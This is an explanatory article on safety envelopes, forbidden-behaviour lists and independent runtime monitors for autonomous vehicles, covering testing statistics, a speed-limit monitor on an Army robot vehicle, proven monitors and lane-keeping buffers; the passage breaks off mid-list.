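# Safety envelopes and forbidden-behaviour lists for autonomous vehicles

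## What safety envelopes and forbidden-behaviour lists are, and why engineers turned to them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Before anyone can judge whether that software is safe, someone has to specify how it must behave. Engineers can write a full performance specification, which defines the correct or best behaviour in every situation the vehicle can meet, or a partial specification, which sets only limits and leaves the choice within them open. Safety envelopes and forbidden-behaviour lists are two forms of partial specification. A safety envelope is a bounded set of vehicle states or actions that count as safe, while a forbidden-behaviour list names actions or outcomes that the vehicle must not produce. Both appear in research prototypes, mathematical models of traffic, a United Nations regulation and the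 driverless taxis that now carry passengers in American cities.

When a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped half across its lane on a two-way street with its hazard lights on, a full performance specification has to settle whether the car waits or goes round. That depends on whether the van's driver is about to come back, how far off the oncoming traffic is and how fast it is moving, whether the law lets a driver cross the centre line, and how much room to leave in case a door opens. It also depends on whether somebody might step out from in front of the van, where the car's cameras can't see. If the car waits, the specification needs a rule for how long. Rain changes several of the answers, and so does a second van twenty metres further on. The engineers then have to work out separate rules for a refuse lorry, a fallen tree and a police officer waving traffic through.

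A list of prohibitions for the same street might have three rules: the car must not touch anything, must not enter the oncoming lane unless that lane will stay clear until the car is back in its own, and must not drive too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors cover. These rules apply equally well to the lorry and the tree. But following them isn't enough for good driving, since a car could sit behind the van until evening without breaking any of them.

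### Why a full specification is out of reach

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) explains why the car industry's usual method of assuring software fails for autonomous vehicles. The method comes from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronics and software, which arranges development in the shape of a V. Engineers write requirements, then a design, then code down the left arm, and run tests up the right arm. Each test checks the software against the document at the same level on the left, which engineers need in order to define what counts as passing.

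Nobody can gather a complete set of requirements for an autonomous vehicle. The possible scenarios and faults combine in too many ways, as Koopman (2017) points out in the keynote abstract *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. Developers instead collect examples and train a machine-learning model on them. In practice the training data then serve as the requirements, as Koopman and Wagner observe, but they are a poor substitute. An engineer cannot look through a few million recordings and work out what the car will do in a given situation, or tell whether the collection is complete. If a moderately rare case is missing, the car may respond unexpectedly, even if a person would find that case almost identical to one in the data.

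One might hope to skip the documents and simply drive until the record speaks for itself. Koopman and Wagner work out what that would take, using New York's licensed taxis as the human standard. The fleet had 13,437 vehicles averaging 70,000 miles a year, or about 941 million miles in all, and it had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015. That is one per 134 million miles. If such crashes arrive at random and independently, at a rate of λ per mile, then the probability of driving *t* miles without one is

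R(t) = e^(−λt).

To claim with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet is at least as safe as the taxis, a developer needs enough crash-free miles that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the taxis would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives *t* as roughly 3/λ, or 401 million miles. For 99% confidence, the figure is 617 million. These numbers are optimistic because they assume that no serious crash happens during testing and that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive.

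Software on which lives depend usually faces a much stricter target than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA put the usual requirement at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a single test vehicle running day and night would take about 114,000 years, on average, to have its first failure. Ten thousand vehicles would need more than eleven years, and a single failure is far too few to support a statistical conclusion. The target is not excessive for cars, because a million of them, each driving an hour a day, would reach a billion hours in under three years.

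Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to company data in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 11 million hours, or about one per cent of a billion hours. This is plenty of evidence for common harms. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and an insurers' research institute, using 50 million of the miles, found 81% fewer per mile. The evidence on the rarest and worst harms is still limited. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes.

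A further difficulty, which more driving does not solve, is that the software keeps changing. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that autonomous cars kill less often than human drivers do. Waymo has almost driven that far. But a record of few accidents is evidence about the software that produced it, and Jackson and colleagues point out that every change to the code undermines the inference. That is a strict view, since most updates leave most of the behaviour unchanged, but nobody can say in advance which ones do.

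Fixing faults as they appear may not help much either. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 different surprises, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each one about ten times, and with luck the developers would fix them all. The second has 100,000 different surprises, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal one per cent of them, and fixing those would let the car go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of one million. Which vehicle is closer to a real one depends on how many kinds of rare event occur in real driving, and Koopman put a question mark on his slide about this.

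### A second set of requirements, and a second piece of software

Koopman and Wagner propose writing a separate set of requirements that concern safety alone. The functional requirements cover getting past the van smoothly, legally and without annoying the passengers, and they can stay vague, incomplete or implicit in training data. The safety requirements must be explicit and few enough for people to write down and check. A monitor, which is conventional software with no machine learning, enforces all of them and stops the vehicle if it detects an unsafe output or state. If the learned software drives badly but stays within the limits, Koopman and Wagner call that a drivability problem. They write that such monitors "worry about safety, not 'correctness'". They cite practical successes, including an over-speed shutdown on an unmanned vehicle in 2009, but add that one must be clever in defining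 what "safe" means.

Engineers call this arrangement doer/checker, or monitor/actuator. (The "actuator" here is the driving software, not the motor that turns the wheels.) The doer reads the sensors and proposes a path. The checker compares the proposed path, or the state of the vehicle, with the safety requirements. If the requirements are met, the command goes to the steering and brakes. If not, the checker substitutes a fallback response, such as braking to a stop. Koopman assigns the two components different safety integrity levels, which are grades of rigour in development. The doer can have a low level, but the checker needs a high one because safety depends entirely on it.

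Safety envelopes have a precedent in aviation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller for best performance alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747, so that the aircraft stays within the envelope of the simpler design.

The arrangement is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the doer, which is reasonable to expect because the checker has a smaller task. To get past the van well, the doer has to search through a great many paths and timings and rank them by comfort, progress, legality and risk. The checker receives one path and has to establish only whether it keeps clear of the van and whether the oncoming lane is empty for long enough, not whether a better path exists. Similarly, filling in a sudoku grid is hard, but checking a finished one is quick. Koopman wrote in 2017 that checking is not necessarily easy,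 but that there is "reason to believe" it is easier than building perfect, optimised behaviour.

### Envelopes and lists as sets

Let X be the set of all states that the vehicle and its surroundings can be in, and S the subset that is truly safe. Nobody knows S exactly. An engineer who draws an envelope chooses a set E and allows the vehicle to be only in states within it. An engineer who writes a list chooses forbidden sets F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ and allows the vehicle to be in any state outside them. In principle, each form can be converted into the other, since the states a list doesn't forbid are themselves a set of permitted states. In practice, the forms differ in whether people have to describe the permitted states or the forbidden ones, and therefore in whether a state they forgot is forbidden or permitted.

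These rules can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against safe behaviour. It happens when the vehicle is in S but outside an envelope E that is too small, or when a prohibition is too broad. For example, "never cross the centre line" strands the car behind the van even when passing would be safe. A missed hazard is dangerous behaviour that the rules allow. It happens when the list is too short, so that no Fᵢ covers some state outside S, or when the envelope is so large that it includes dangerous states.

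An envelope and a list can lead a car to respond differently to an object the engineers never thought of. Suppose something has slid off a van's roof and lies across the road. If the envelope consists of stretches of road that the software has positively classified as clear, the object lies outside it and the car stops. If the list forbids hitting vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs, it doesn't cover the object and the car drives on. Stopping is a false alarm if the object is a roll of carpet, but driving on is a missed hazard if it is a steel girder.

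Permissiveness is how much of the truly safe behaviour a specification still allows. Koopman (2020), in *Motion Metrics (Metrics Episode 7)*, describes it as freedom of movement and gives the limiting case of a car that is perfectly safe because it never leaves the garage. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, make the trade-off between safety and permissiveness exact for robots. They start with an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, and call any state that violates it catastrophic. In their example, the robot's speed must stay at or below 3 metres per second, beyond which harm is inevitable. Braking only at 3 would be too late, so the monitor applies the emergency brake above 2. The speeds from 2 to 3 become warning states, and every route from a safe state to a catastrophic one must pass through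 a warning state. This margin of 1 metre per second reduces permissiveness, because the robot can never travel steadily at 2.5, although that speed would harm nobody.

To measure how much a monitor's rules restrict a robot, Machin and colleagues use a program to check whether the robot can still reach each non-catastrophic state and whether it can stay there. They report that ensuring safety usually means losing some of the robot's ability to stay in these states. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a page from LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where most of the team worked, gives the minimum requirement that a mobile robot must always be able to reach a speed above zero.

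Jackson and colleagues raise a serious objection to the whole plan. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (seldom raising false alarms) and sensitive (missing few hazards). They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can have any two of these properties but not all three, because the hard part is perception. For example, a monitor might use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If it brakes only when at least a tenth of the laser points come back from close by, it will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If the threshold is low enough to catch the motorcycle, the car will brake for falling snow. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it would be too complicated to verify.

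Their own remedy is for the doer to select sensor readings that show the path is clear. The sensors sign the readings so that no other component can forge them, and the monitor checks only whether the readings are sufficient evidence. Koopman had no general answer in 2018 either. His diagram of the vehicle's software assigns doer/checker pairs to control and planning but puts question marks next to perception. The argument that checking is easier than choosing therefore holds for paths but not for detecting what is on the road, and Machin and colleagues get their clean results partly by assuming perfect sensors.

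### Safe, unsafe and the gap between

In the scheme in Koopman's 2017 abstract, engineers describe safe and unsafe regions separately instead of drawing a single boundary, and they may leave states between them that belong to neither. Each of these envelopes covers only one hazard or component, so a vehicle will have several. Full autonomy requires the vehicle to be inside all the safe envelopes at once (their intersection), while being inside any unsafe envelope (their union) is enough to trigger the fallback response.

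Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car passing the van is safe with at least 1 metre of clearance and unsafe with less than half a metre. Suppose also that a passing speed of up to 20 km/h is safe and anything above 30 km/h is unsafe. A car that passes at 1.2 metres and 15 km/h is inside both safe envelopes and carries on. At 1.2 metres and 35 km/h, the clearance is safe, but the speed alone triggers the fallback. At 70 centimetres and 15 km/h, the speed is safe, but the clearance is in the gap between safe and unsafe.

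Koopman proposed human supervision in the gap, where the system cannot establish that it is safe. That was reasonable in 2017, when test vehicles had a safety driver at the wheel. A car with nobody in it cannot rely on supervision from the driver's seat, so its engineers must treat the gap as either safe or unsafe. Treating it as unsafe is more cautious but makes the whole gap a source of potential false alarms. Adding envelopes also makes the system more cautious, because each new one can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. The system then catches more hazards but has less room to drive.

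Koopman recommends under-approximating the safe region, which means drawing a simple shape wholly inside it and giving up the rest. A fixed clearance of 1 metre is one such shape. It rules out creeping past the van at walking pace with 60 centimetres to spare, which a careful human would readily do. A more accurate boundary, such as a clearance that varies with speed, would allow the manoeuvre, but it needs more terms, more measurements and more proof. Koopman expected developers to refine their boundaries over time, enlarging the safe envelopes, shrinking the unsafe ones and closing the gaps as their confidence grew.

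### Collision-free and already too late

A monitor whose unsafe region contained only collisions would be useless, because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his online textbook on planning algorithms, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can save it. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named this an inevitable collision state, meaning one from which every path the system can follow eventually leads to a collision with a fixed or moving obstacle.

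LaValle formally defines the region of such states as all those from which every possible sequence of control actions eventually leads to a collision. At very low speed the region is hardly bigger than the obstacle, but it grows with the square of the speed because stopping distance does. A vehicle at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs v²/2a to stop. For a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h, before any delay in reacting.

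A useful limit therefore has to lie outside this region, where rescue is still possible. The Simplex architecture, a general version of the doer/checker design that Jackson and colleagues describe, sets its limit using a recovery region, the set of states from which a simple, trusted controller can always keep the system safe. That controller takes over at the region's edge. The exact boundary is hard to compute for a car in traffic. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, and that the problem gets worse with more momentum and clutter. Engineers instead use cruder tests that a computer can evaluate many times a second, such as the safe-following-distance formula in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.

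A vehicle can end up outside its safety envelope even if the boundary is perfectly defined. Koopman gives the example of a car that follows another at a proper distance until a third cuts in between them, leaving it too close through no fault of its own. He also describes a green light on a crowded street, with pedestrians waiting at the kerb. If one jumps out at the last moment, no car moving at a useful speed can be certain of stopping. A rule that covers only safe states gives no guidance in either case, so he wants further rules for restoring safety, or at least reducing the risk, once the vehicle is outside the envelope.

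The fallback response is a design problem for the same reason. Koopman and Wagner note that after the monitor shuts down the main software, something still has to bring the car to the roadside or to a halt in its lane. They considered this the easier part because it takes only a few seconds, which leaves little time for anything else to fail, and mainly requires stopping the vehicle. Whether stopping is safe depends on the car's location and surroundings.

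That leaves four questions to ask about any envelope or list. How simple is the rule, and can anybody verify the code that enforces it? How permissive is it, and does it ever let the car get past the van? Which hazards does it miss? What does the vehicle do when it reaches the limit?

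## A speed limit enforced by a separate monitor

A speed limit is one of the simplest rules a monitor can enforce. In 2009, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University applied one to the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator (APD), a nine-ton unmanned ground vehicle funded by the US Army. The APD had a top speed of 80 km/h. Each of its six wheels had an electric motor in the hub, and it steered by turning the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. A soldier could control it remotely or let it find its own way between GPS waypoints (Osborn and Kerbrat, 2010, *Army testing rugged, autonomous robot vehicle*). According to *Autonomous Platform Demonstrator*, a page from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), it was the first unmanned ground vehicle to use the Safety Monitor, an independent component that could stop the vehicle whatever the driving software commanded.

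The Army wanted soldiers to be able to work beside unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009), in *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, accept fences and large stand-off distances during testing but call them infeasible in real use. Their monitor was meant to ensure that an operator could always stop the vehicle and that the vehicle kept to the speed limit the operator set. Both safeguards let people stand closer. At 10 km/h, a vehicle needs only a sixty-fourth of the braking distance it would need at 80 km/h, but soldiers can rely on that shorter distance only if the speed limit is reliably enforced.

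### From hazard to shutdown

Wagner and colleagues define run-time safety invariants as concise, formal expressions of the critical properties that make a system safe. "Run-time" means a computer checks them while the vehicle is driving. Their first example is that the vehicle's speed doesn't exceed the operator's limit.

To find the invariants, the team began with a fault tree, a diagram that traces each dangerous outcome back to the failures that could cause it. They used electromechanical safeguards for some hazards and described the most serious of the rest by the behaviour each would produce. Four of the faults would produce the same behaviour, a vehicle going faster than its speed limit. The vehicle controller might misread the message containing the limit, fail to store the limit, or fail to apply it to outgoing commands, or the wheel motor control might malfunction.

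A single comparison therefore catches all four. It would also catch a fifth that nobody had thought of, such as a bug in next month's software update, which is why Wagner and colleagues write that they "needn't enumerate detailed causes of hazards". They did still have to enumerate the hazards themselves, because a danger missing from the fault tree gets no invariant. Their final list has five conditions, any of which stops the vehicle:

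- the operator commands an emergency stop;
- the monitor receives no valid signal from the operator's interface;
- the monitor receives no valid driving command from the vehicle controller;
- the speed exceeds the operator's limit;
- two separate measurements of the speed disagree.

None of the invariants covers steering or obstacles. The APD's navigation software could avoid obstacles, but the monitor didn't check whether it had. With a limit of 10 km/h, the vehicle could hit a soldier at 9 km/h without violating any invariant.

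When a violation occurs, the monitor switches from a safe to an unsafe state and triggers the emergency stop by setting its signal to a separate controller low. The controller applies the mechanical brakes if any of its inputs goes low, so a loss of power to the monitor should also stop the vehicle. The team required that no other component be able to override or disable this mechanism. The vehicle can move again only when all the invariants hold and the operator has issued a reset.

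### What the monitor has to sense

To enforce the limit, the monitor needs to know both the limit and the vehicle's actual speed. It reads the limit from the operator interface's data packets, which include an error-detecting code. In the first design, it calculated the speed by averaging the wheel speeds that the motor controllers reported. But when the team added the monitor to the fault tree, they found a new high-priority hazard in that the monitor might fail to measure speed. The team could not thoroughly verify the motor controllers, which were a vendor's black boxes, and a firmware change might have unexpected effects. A fault in one controller could make the vehicle speed up and also prevent the monitor from detecting the increase.

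The team therefore put Hall-effect sensors, which detect magnetic fields, in the wheel hubs and wired them directly to the monitor. These sensors shared no firmware or data connection with the motor controllers and had largely separate power supplies. The fifth invariant compares the two measurements. This makes the monitor more sensitive but causes more false alarms, since a broken sensor now stops a vehicle travelling at a safe speed. Both measurements come from the rotation of the wheels, so if the wheels lock and the vehicle slides on a muddy slope, both will read zero and the comparison will not detect the movement.

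A bug in the driving software should cause only unnecessary stops, but a bug in the monitor removes the protection and may go unnoticed until the driving software fails too. The team kept the monitor's code to one loop that reads the inputs, evaluates the invariants as true or false, updates the state, sets the emergency-stop output and reports its status. If a self-check fails, the monitor halts and an independent hardware timer triggers the stop. The team also had something definite to test in each invariant.

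Reliability theory gives a further reason to keep the monitor simple. Suppose the driving software breaks the speed limit on one occasion in 1,000 and the monitor misses one violation in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that both will fail together once in a million, but that assumes the failures are independent, and whatever confuses one program may also confuse the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which presumably contains faults, and a channel B so simple and so thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it has none. In that case, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a simple product gives a conservative bound:

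P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

Here pfd_A is the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and pnp_B is the probability that B is not perfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B contains any fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Engineers can plausibly claim that a loop of comparisons is perfect, but they can hardly claim this for a program that recognises pedestrians. Even a perfect program gives the wrong answer if its sensors are wrong, so the APD needed the second set of sensors.

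Koopman and Wagner cited the APD's over-speed shutdown as a success, but their slides give no figures for how often it acted or how many of the stops were false alarms, which makes it harder to judge how well the monitor worked in practice. The evidence that such monitors find real faults is somewhat firmer. In *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues ran a more elaborate monitor, with rules that could include time limits, on logs from a research vehicle's tests and detected violations of several safety requirements.

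### Beyond shutting down

An emergency stop suits a test vehicle with an operator at hand. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues write in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that monitors had so far been most successful on remotely controlled vehicles, and that it was unclear how best to use them with software that plans its own path. Their invention (US patent 10,962,972, owned by Carnegie Mellon) keeps the vehicle under control after a checker has shut down the doer.

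The system has two channels, each with a planner (the doer) and a safety gate (the checker). The primary planner works out how to reach the destination, while the "safing" planner constantly prepares a way to stop. The safing planner first looks for a path that brings the vehicle to a halt at the side of the road under maximum braking. If there is none, it looks for the safe stop that deviates least from the original path, and then allows progressively larger changes of heading. The safety gates reject any path that crosses an occupied square on a grid map. A selector uses the primary path if its gate has approved it, and otherwise the safing path. If neither is available, the selector cuts the throttle and applies the brakes.

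Every safing path must end with the vehicle stopped. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that swerves round a tree, returns to its original speed, and then encounters a boulder that was beyond sensor range when the swerve began.

The primary planner could also choose a collision-free path that makes the prepared stop impossible, for example by accelerating too hard. The safing channel therefore supplies a "permissive envelope", a range of accelerations and changes in curvature within which the stop remains achievable. The primary gate rejects any command outside this range, even if the path is clear. If the safing planner can't find a new safe path, its gate uses the last good one and keeps rechecking it against the current map. After a fixed time, the gate stops sending output and the selector brakes.

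Unlike the Simplex architecture, this design needs no trusted backup controller. Koopman and colleagues allow both planners to fail in any way, even maliciously, because the gates check both. Only the gates and the selector need high integrity. However, unreliable planners reduce availability by making the vehicle stop or switch to the safing channel more often. Some of these stops are avoidable. In the example implementation, which used a simulated vehicle, a fault in the software that executed the primary path led to an emergency stop because the safing planner received no notice of the fault.

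The patented design also relies on the map representing every obstacle. If an object is missing from the map, the gates will approve a path through it.

### A monitor derived from a proof

The APD's engineers relied on tests and code reviews to show that their monitor was correct. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), also at Carnegie Mellon, set out to prove a monitor of their own correct. They used VeriPhy, a set of tools that turns a proven mathematical model of a robot into a monitor in machine code and connects the two with a chain of proofs.

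The introductory example is a robot moving along a straight line that can change speed instantly. Let d be the distance left, V the top speed and T the longest time between two control decisions. The robot must stop unless d ≥ TV. It can't travel further than TV before the next decision, so if d is not negative at the start of a cycle, it won't be negative at the end. The same argument applies to every later cycle, which proves the robot safe for any length of time.

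The full model has acceleration, braking and curves. The robot follows lines and arcs from one waypoint to the next, within a tolerance ε, and each waypoint has a minimum and a maximum speed. Unlike the APD's limit, these apply only at the waypoint, so the robot may exceed the maximum on the way if it can still slow down in time. On a straight line, the monitor accepts an acceleration *a* if the speed will stay at or below the maximum v_h during the next cycle, or if

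vT + ½aT² + ((v + aT)² − v_h²)/2B + ε ≤ D,

where v is the current speed, B the maximum braking rate and D the distance to the waypoint. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers during the next cycle, and the third gives the distance it then needs to brake to v_h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is travelling at 10 m/s towards a waypoint where the speed limit is 5 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², T is 0.1 seconds, and ε is 1 metre. The robot needs about 9.9 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s² and still slow down in time. The monitor therefore allows the acceleration with 12 metres left, but with 9 metres left it rejects the command and brakes at the maximum rate. Slowing to 5 m/s then takes 8.5 metres, including the tolerance.

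Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the robot is within ε of its waypoint, its speed is within the limits. They also prove that the robot can always reach the waypoint as long as it is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, which rules out a monitor that keeps the robot safe by never letting it move. The two proofs took 279 and 589 manual interactions, but they can be reused for other robots that fit the model.

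The monitor checks the commands and also the physics, meaning whether the robot's measured motion matches the model. It brakes if either check fails. The proof covers the result when a command fails, but the strong guarantee no longer applies when the physics check fails. The team tested both checks on three courses in AirSim, a driving simulator, with ε set to 1 metre. A "bang-bang" controller steered hard left or hard right, while three PD controllers steered more gently, according to the size of the error. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table gives each driver's average speed and how often the physics check failed.

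| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Clover (wide, fast curves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.78 m/s, 18.6% | did not finish |
| PD1 | 6.32 m/s, 8.23% | 3.95 m/s, 3.95% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD2 | 7.16 m/s, 8.5% | 4.43 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD3 | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.69 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.92 m/s, 41.3% | 9.66 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

The model's assumptions failed more often at higher speeds. On the rectangle, PD3 drove twice as fast as PD1, and its failure rate was 14%, compared with about 8% for PD1. On the tight turns, PD3 was less than 1 m/s faster, but its failure rate was nearly three times as high. The command check failed far less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time.

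Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the assumptions hold in practice. That conclusion is fair for the slower courses, but on the clover course the strong guarantee was absent about two-thirds of the time with each of the three PD controllers, so the lack of violations there was only observed in a few simulated drives. The proofs also assume perfect sensing and waypoints that keep the robot clear of obstacles.

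More recent work applies the method to realistic driving software. ModelPlex, the tool that derives the monitor's conditions, needs only the values before and after each decision, so it can treat the controller as a black box. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this approach to a neural network that drives on a highway. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a similar, hand-coded monitor for the path-following controller in the Autoware driving system.

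### Why speed is the easy case

Speed is a single number that a vehicle can measure with wheel sensors, without identifying anything on the road. If the speed is too high, the correction is to slow down, although stopping in traffic can create a hazard. Controlling position is harder, even in simulation with perfect sensors. Bohrer and colleagues attribute the high failure rate on the clover to tracking error, meaning that the cars strayed from the curve.

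The APD's rule was also simple because a person chose the limit. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* explains that the monitor's rules can vary with the vehicle's mission and how close people are. An operator who sees soldiers nearby can lower the limit, but a driverless taxi's software has to work out a safe speed from the road, visibility and traffic, so the limit again depends on perception.

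A rule about staying in the lane has neither advantage. Cameras or other sensors have to find the lane's edges. The vehicle can also be too far to either side, so steering it away from one edge moves it towards the other.

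## Staying in the lane, with a margin

"Stay within the lane boundaries, plus a margin" can describe two opposite rules. The margin may be a buffer inside the line that the car must keep out of, or a tolerance outside the line that the car may enter without a violation. A car 20 cm inside the line breaks a rule with a 30 cm buffer, while a car 20 cm over the line satisfies a rule with a 30 cm tolerance. If two cars meet on a two-way street and both cross the centre line by the full tolerance, their paths overlap by 60 cm.

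Tolerances are useful when engineers judge a drive after it has happened. Foretellix's *Road Departure Checker*, part of a system for testing driving software, reports a warning or an error only when a vehicle's distance off the road exceeds a threshold, so engineers don't get a report every time a tyre touches the verge. Junctions have separate thresholds. A monitor that has to keep the car in its lane needs a buffer, because a car can't stop drifting sideways the moment it reaches the line.

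### How wide the buffer has to be

Let v be the speed at which the car is moving sideways towards the line, and t the time before a steering correction takes effect. The car drifts a distance vt in that time. If the correction then slows the sideways movement at a rate a, the car drifts another v²/2a before the movement stops, by the same formula as for braking. The car may also be nearer the line than its software calculates, by an error of up to e. The buffer b therefore has to be at least

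b = vt + v²/2a + e.

A car 2 metres wide, for example, has 0.75 metres on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane. Suppose it has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, can slow a sideways drift at 1 metre per second squared, and has a position error of at most 10 cm. The table shows how far from the centre the car may be at different drift speeds.

| Sideways speed | Buffer | Offset still allowed |
|---|---|---|
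| 0 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.65 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.54 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.375 m | 0.375 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.61 m | 0.14 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.90 m | none |

At a drift of 1 m/s, the buffer is wider than the space beside the car, so the rule forbids that drift even from the exact centre of the lane. The fastest drift it ever allows is about 0.88 m/s. Cars reach such speeds easily, since at 100 km/h a car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction drifts at about 0.5 m/s, and at two degrees it drifts at nearly 1 m/s. A sharper correction would make the rule more permissive (at 3 metres per second squared, the buffer for a 1 m/s drift shrinks to 0.57 metres), but it would be less comfortable and need a road with enough grip.

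*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of a mathematical method for keeping machines within safe limits, gives a similar formula for lane keeping:

h = d − sign(v)·y − v²/2a.

Here y is the car's offset from the centre of the lane and d is the largest offset allowed. If the car is drifting outwards, h is the room that would remain after a correction, and the controller has to keep h at or above zero. The formula leaves out reaction time and position error, which account for 25 of the 37.5 cm for the example car drifting at 0.5 m/s. An engineer using the formula on a real car would therefore have to reduce d to compensate.

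The barrier method limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. In its simplest form, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. If γ is 2 per second, h may fall at 60 cm per second when 30 cm is left, but only at 10 cm per second when 5 cm is left. The controller makes the smallest change to the driving software's command that satisfies the condition. It usually changes nothing far from the line and intervenes gradually near it, whereas a crude monitor would do nothing until h reached zero and then steer hard. If noise or an error in the model pushes the car past the limit, the same condition brings it back, which partly provides the rules for restoring safety that Koopman wanted. In an experiment with a Khepera, a small laboratory robot, the method kept the robot in a lane at a set following time behind another robot.

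The error e is the hardest number in the buffer to choose. Autoware Foundation's *Lane Departure Checker*, part of the open-source Autoware system, enlarges the car's outline in proportion to the uncertainty of its position, so the buffer grows when positioning gets worse. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* instead uses an allowable probability of failure per hour and the geometry of the lane to derive the largest position error at which a vehicle can still determine that it is in its lane.

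*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that when software finds the lane with a camera, the error also depends on the state of the vehicle. An engineer who wants a single fixed e has to use the worst case everywhere or accept that the true error will sometimes be larger than e. Using the worst case reduces how far the car is allowed to be from the centre. If e is 30 cm instead of 10 cm, the limit for the example car drifting at 0.5 m/s is only 17.5 cm.

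### Proving that a car stays in its lane

A proof that the car stays in its lane needs a condition that carries over from each step to the next, as in Bohrer and colleagues' proof. Being inside the lane is not enough, because a car that is pointing out of the lane can leave it at the next step. Mitra (2026), in *Course Reader Principles of Safe Autonomy (ECE484)*, adds the condition that the car must point along the lane or back towards its centre. The car then never moves further out, and the proof takes only a few lines.

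The proof is this short partly because it leaves out overshoot. At 20 m/s, a car that is 10 cm to the left of the centre and points 30 degrees to the right will be 90 cm to the right of the centre a tenth of a second later. The controller in Mitra's model chooses the next heading from the old position, so the car will still point right, now away from the centre. A complete proof would need a limit on the steering or on the length of a time step.

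Checking each lane line separately can also fail. *Lane Departure Assist*, by Hoehener, Huang and Del Vecchio, describes a car that is already turning so fast that the steering it needs to avoid the right-hand line will carry it over the left-hand one. The paper cites 12,703 deaths after lane departures in the United States in 2013. Its system is meant to prevent departures while interfering with a human driver as little as possible.

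At each step, the system predicts the state the car would be in if it followed the driver's command. From that predicted state, it simulates full left steering to check that the car would stay clear of the right-hand line, and full right steering to check the left-hand line. If either manoeuvre would fail, the system performs that manoeuvre immediately, while it can still work from the car's current state. Otherwise, the driver keeps control. In a simulation with a driver who tended to drift to the right, the system took over the steering at 3.15 seconds and gave it back when the danger had passed.

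Hoehener and colleagues prove that the car never leaves the lane if the lane is straight, its width is known and constant, their model of the car is accurate, and the speed stays constant during an intervention. The system does not switch on during an extreme manoeuvre, and it switches off if the driver leaves the permitted range of speeds or steering angles. These restrictions make the proof possible, but they also remove protection from some drivers who are likely to need it.

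Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, allow for bends. They prove that the car's offset from the lane centre never exceeds 0.9 metres, provided that:

- the speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s (54 to 108 km/h);
- the road turns at no more than 0.1 radians per second, which at 30 m/s means a bend with a radius of at least 300 metres;
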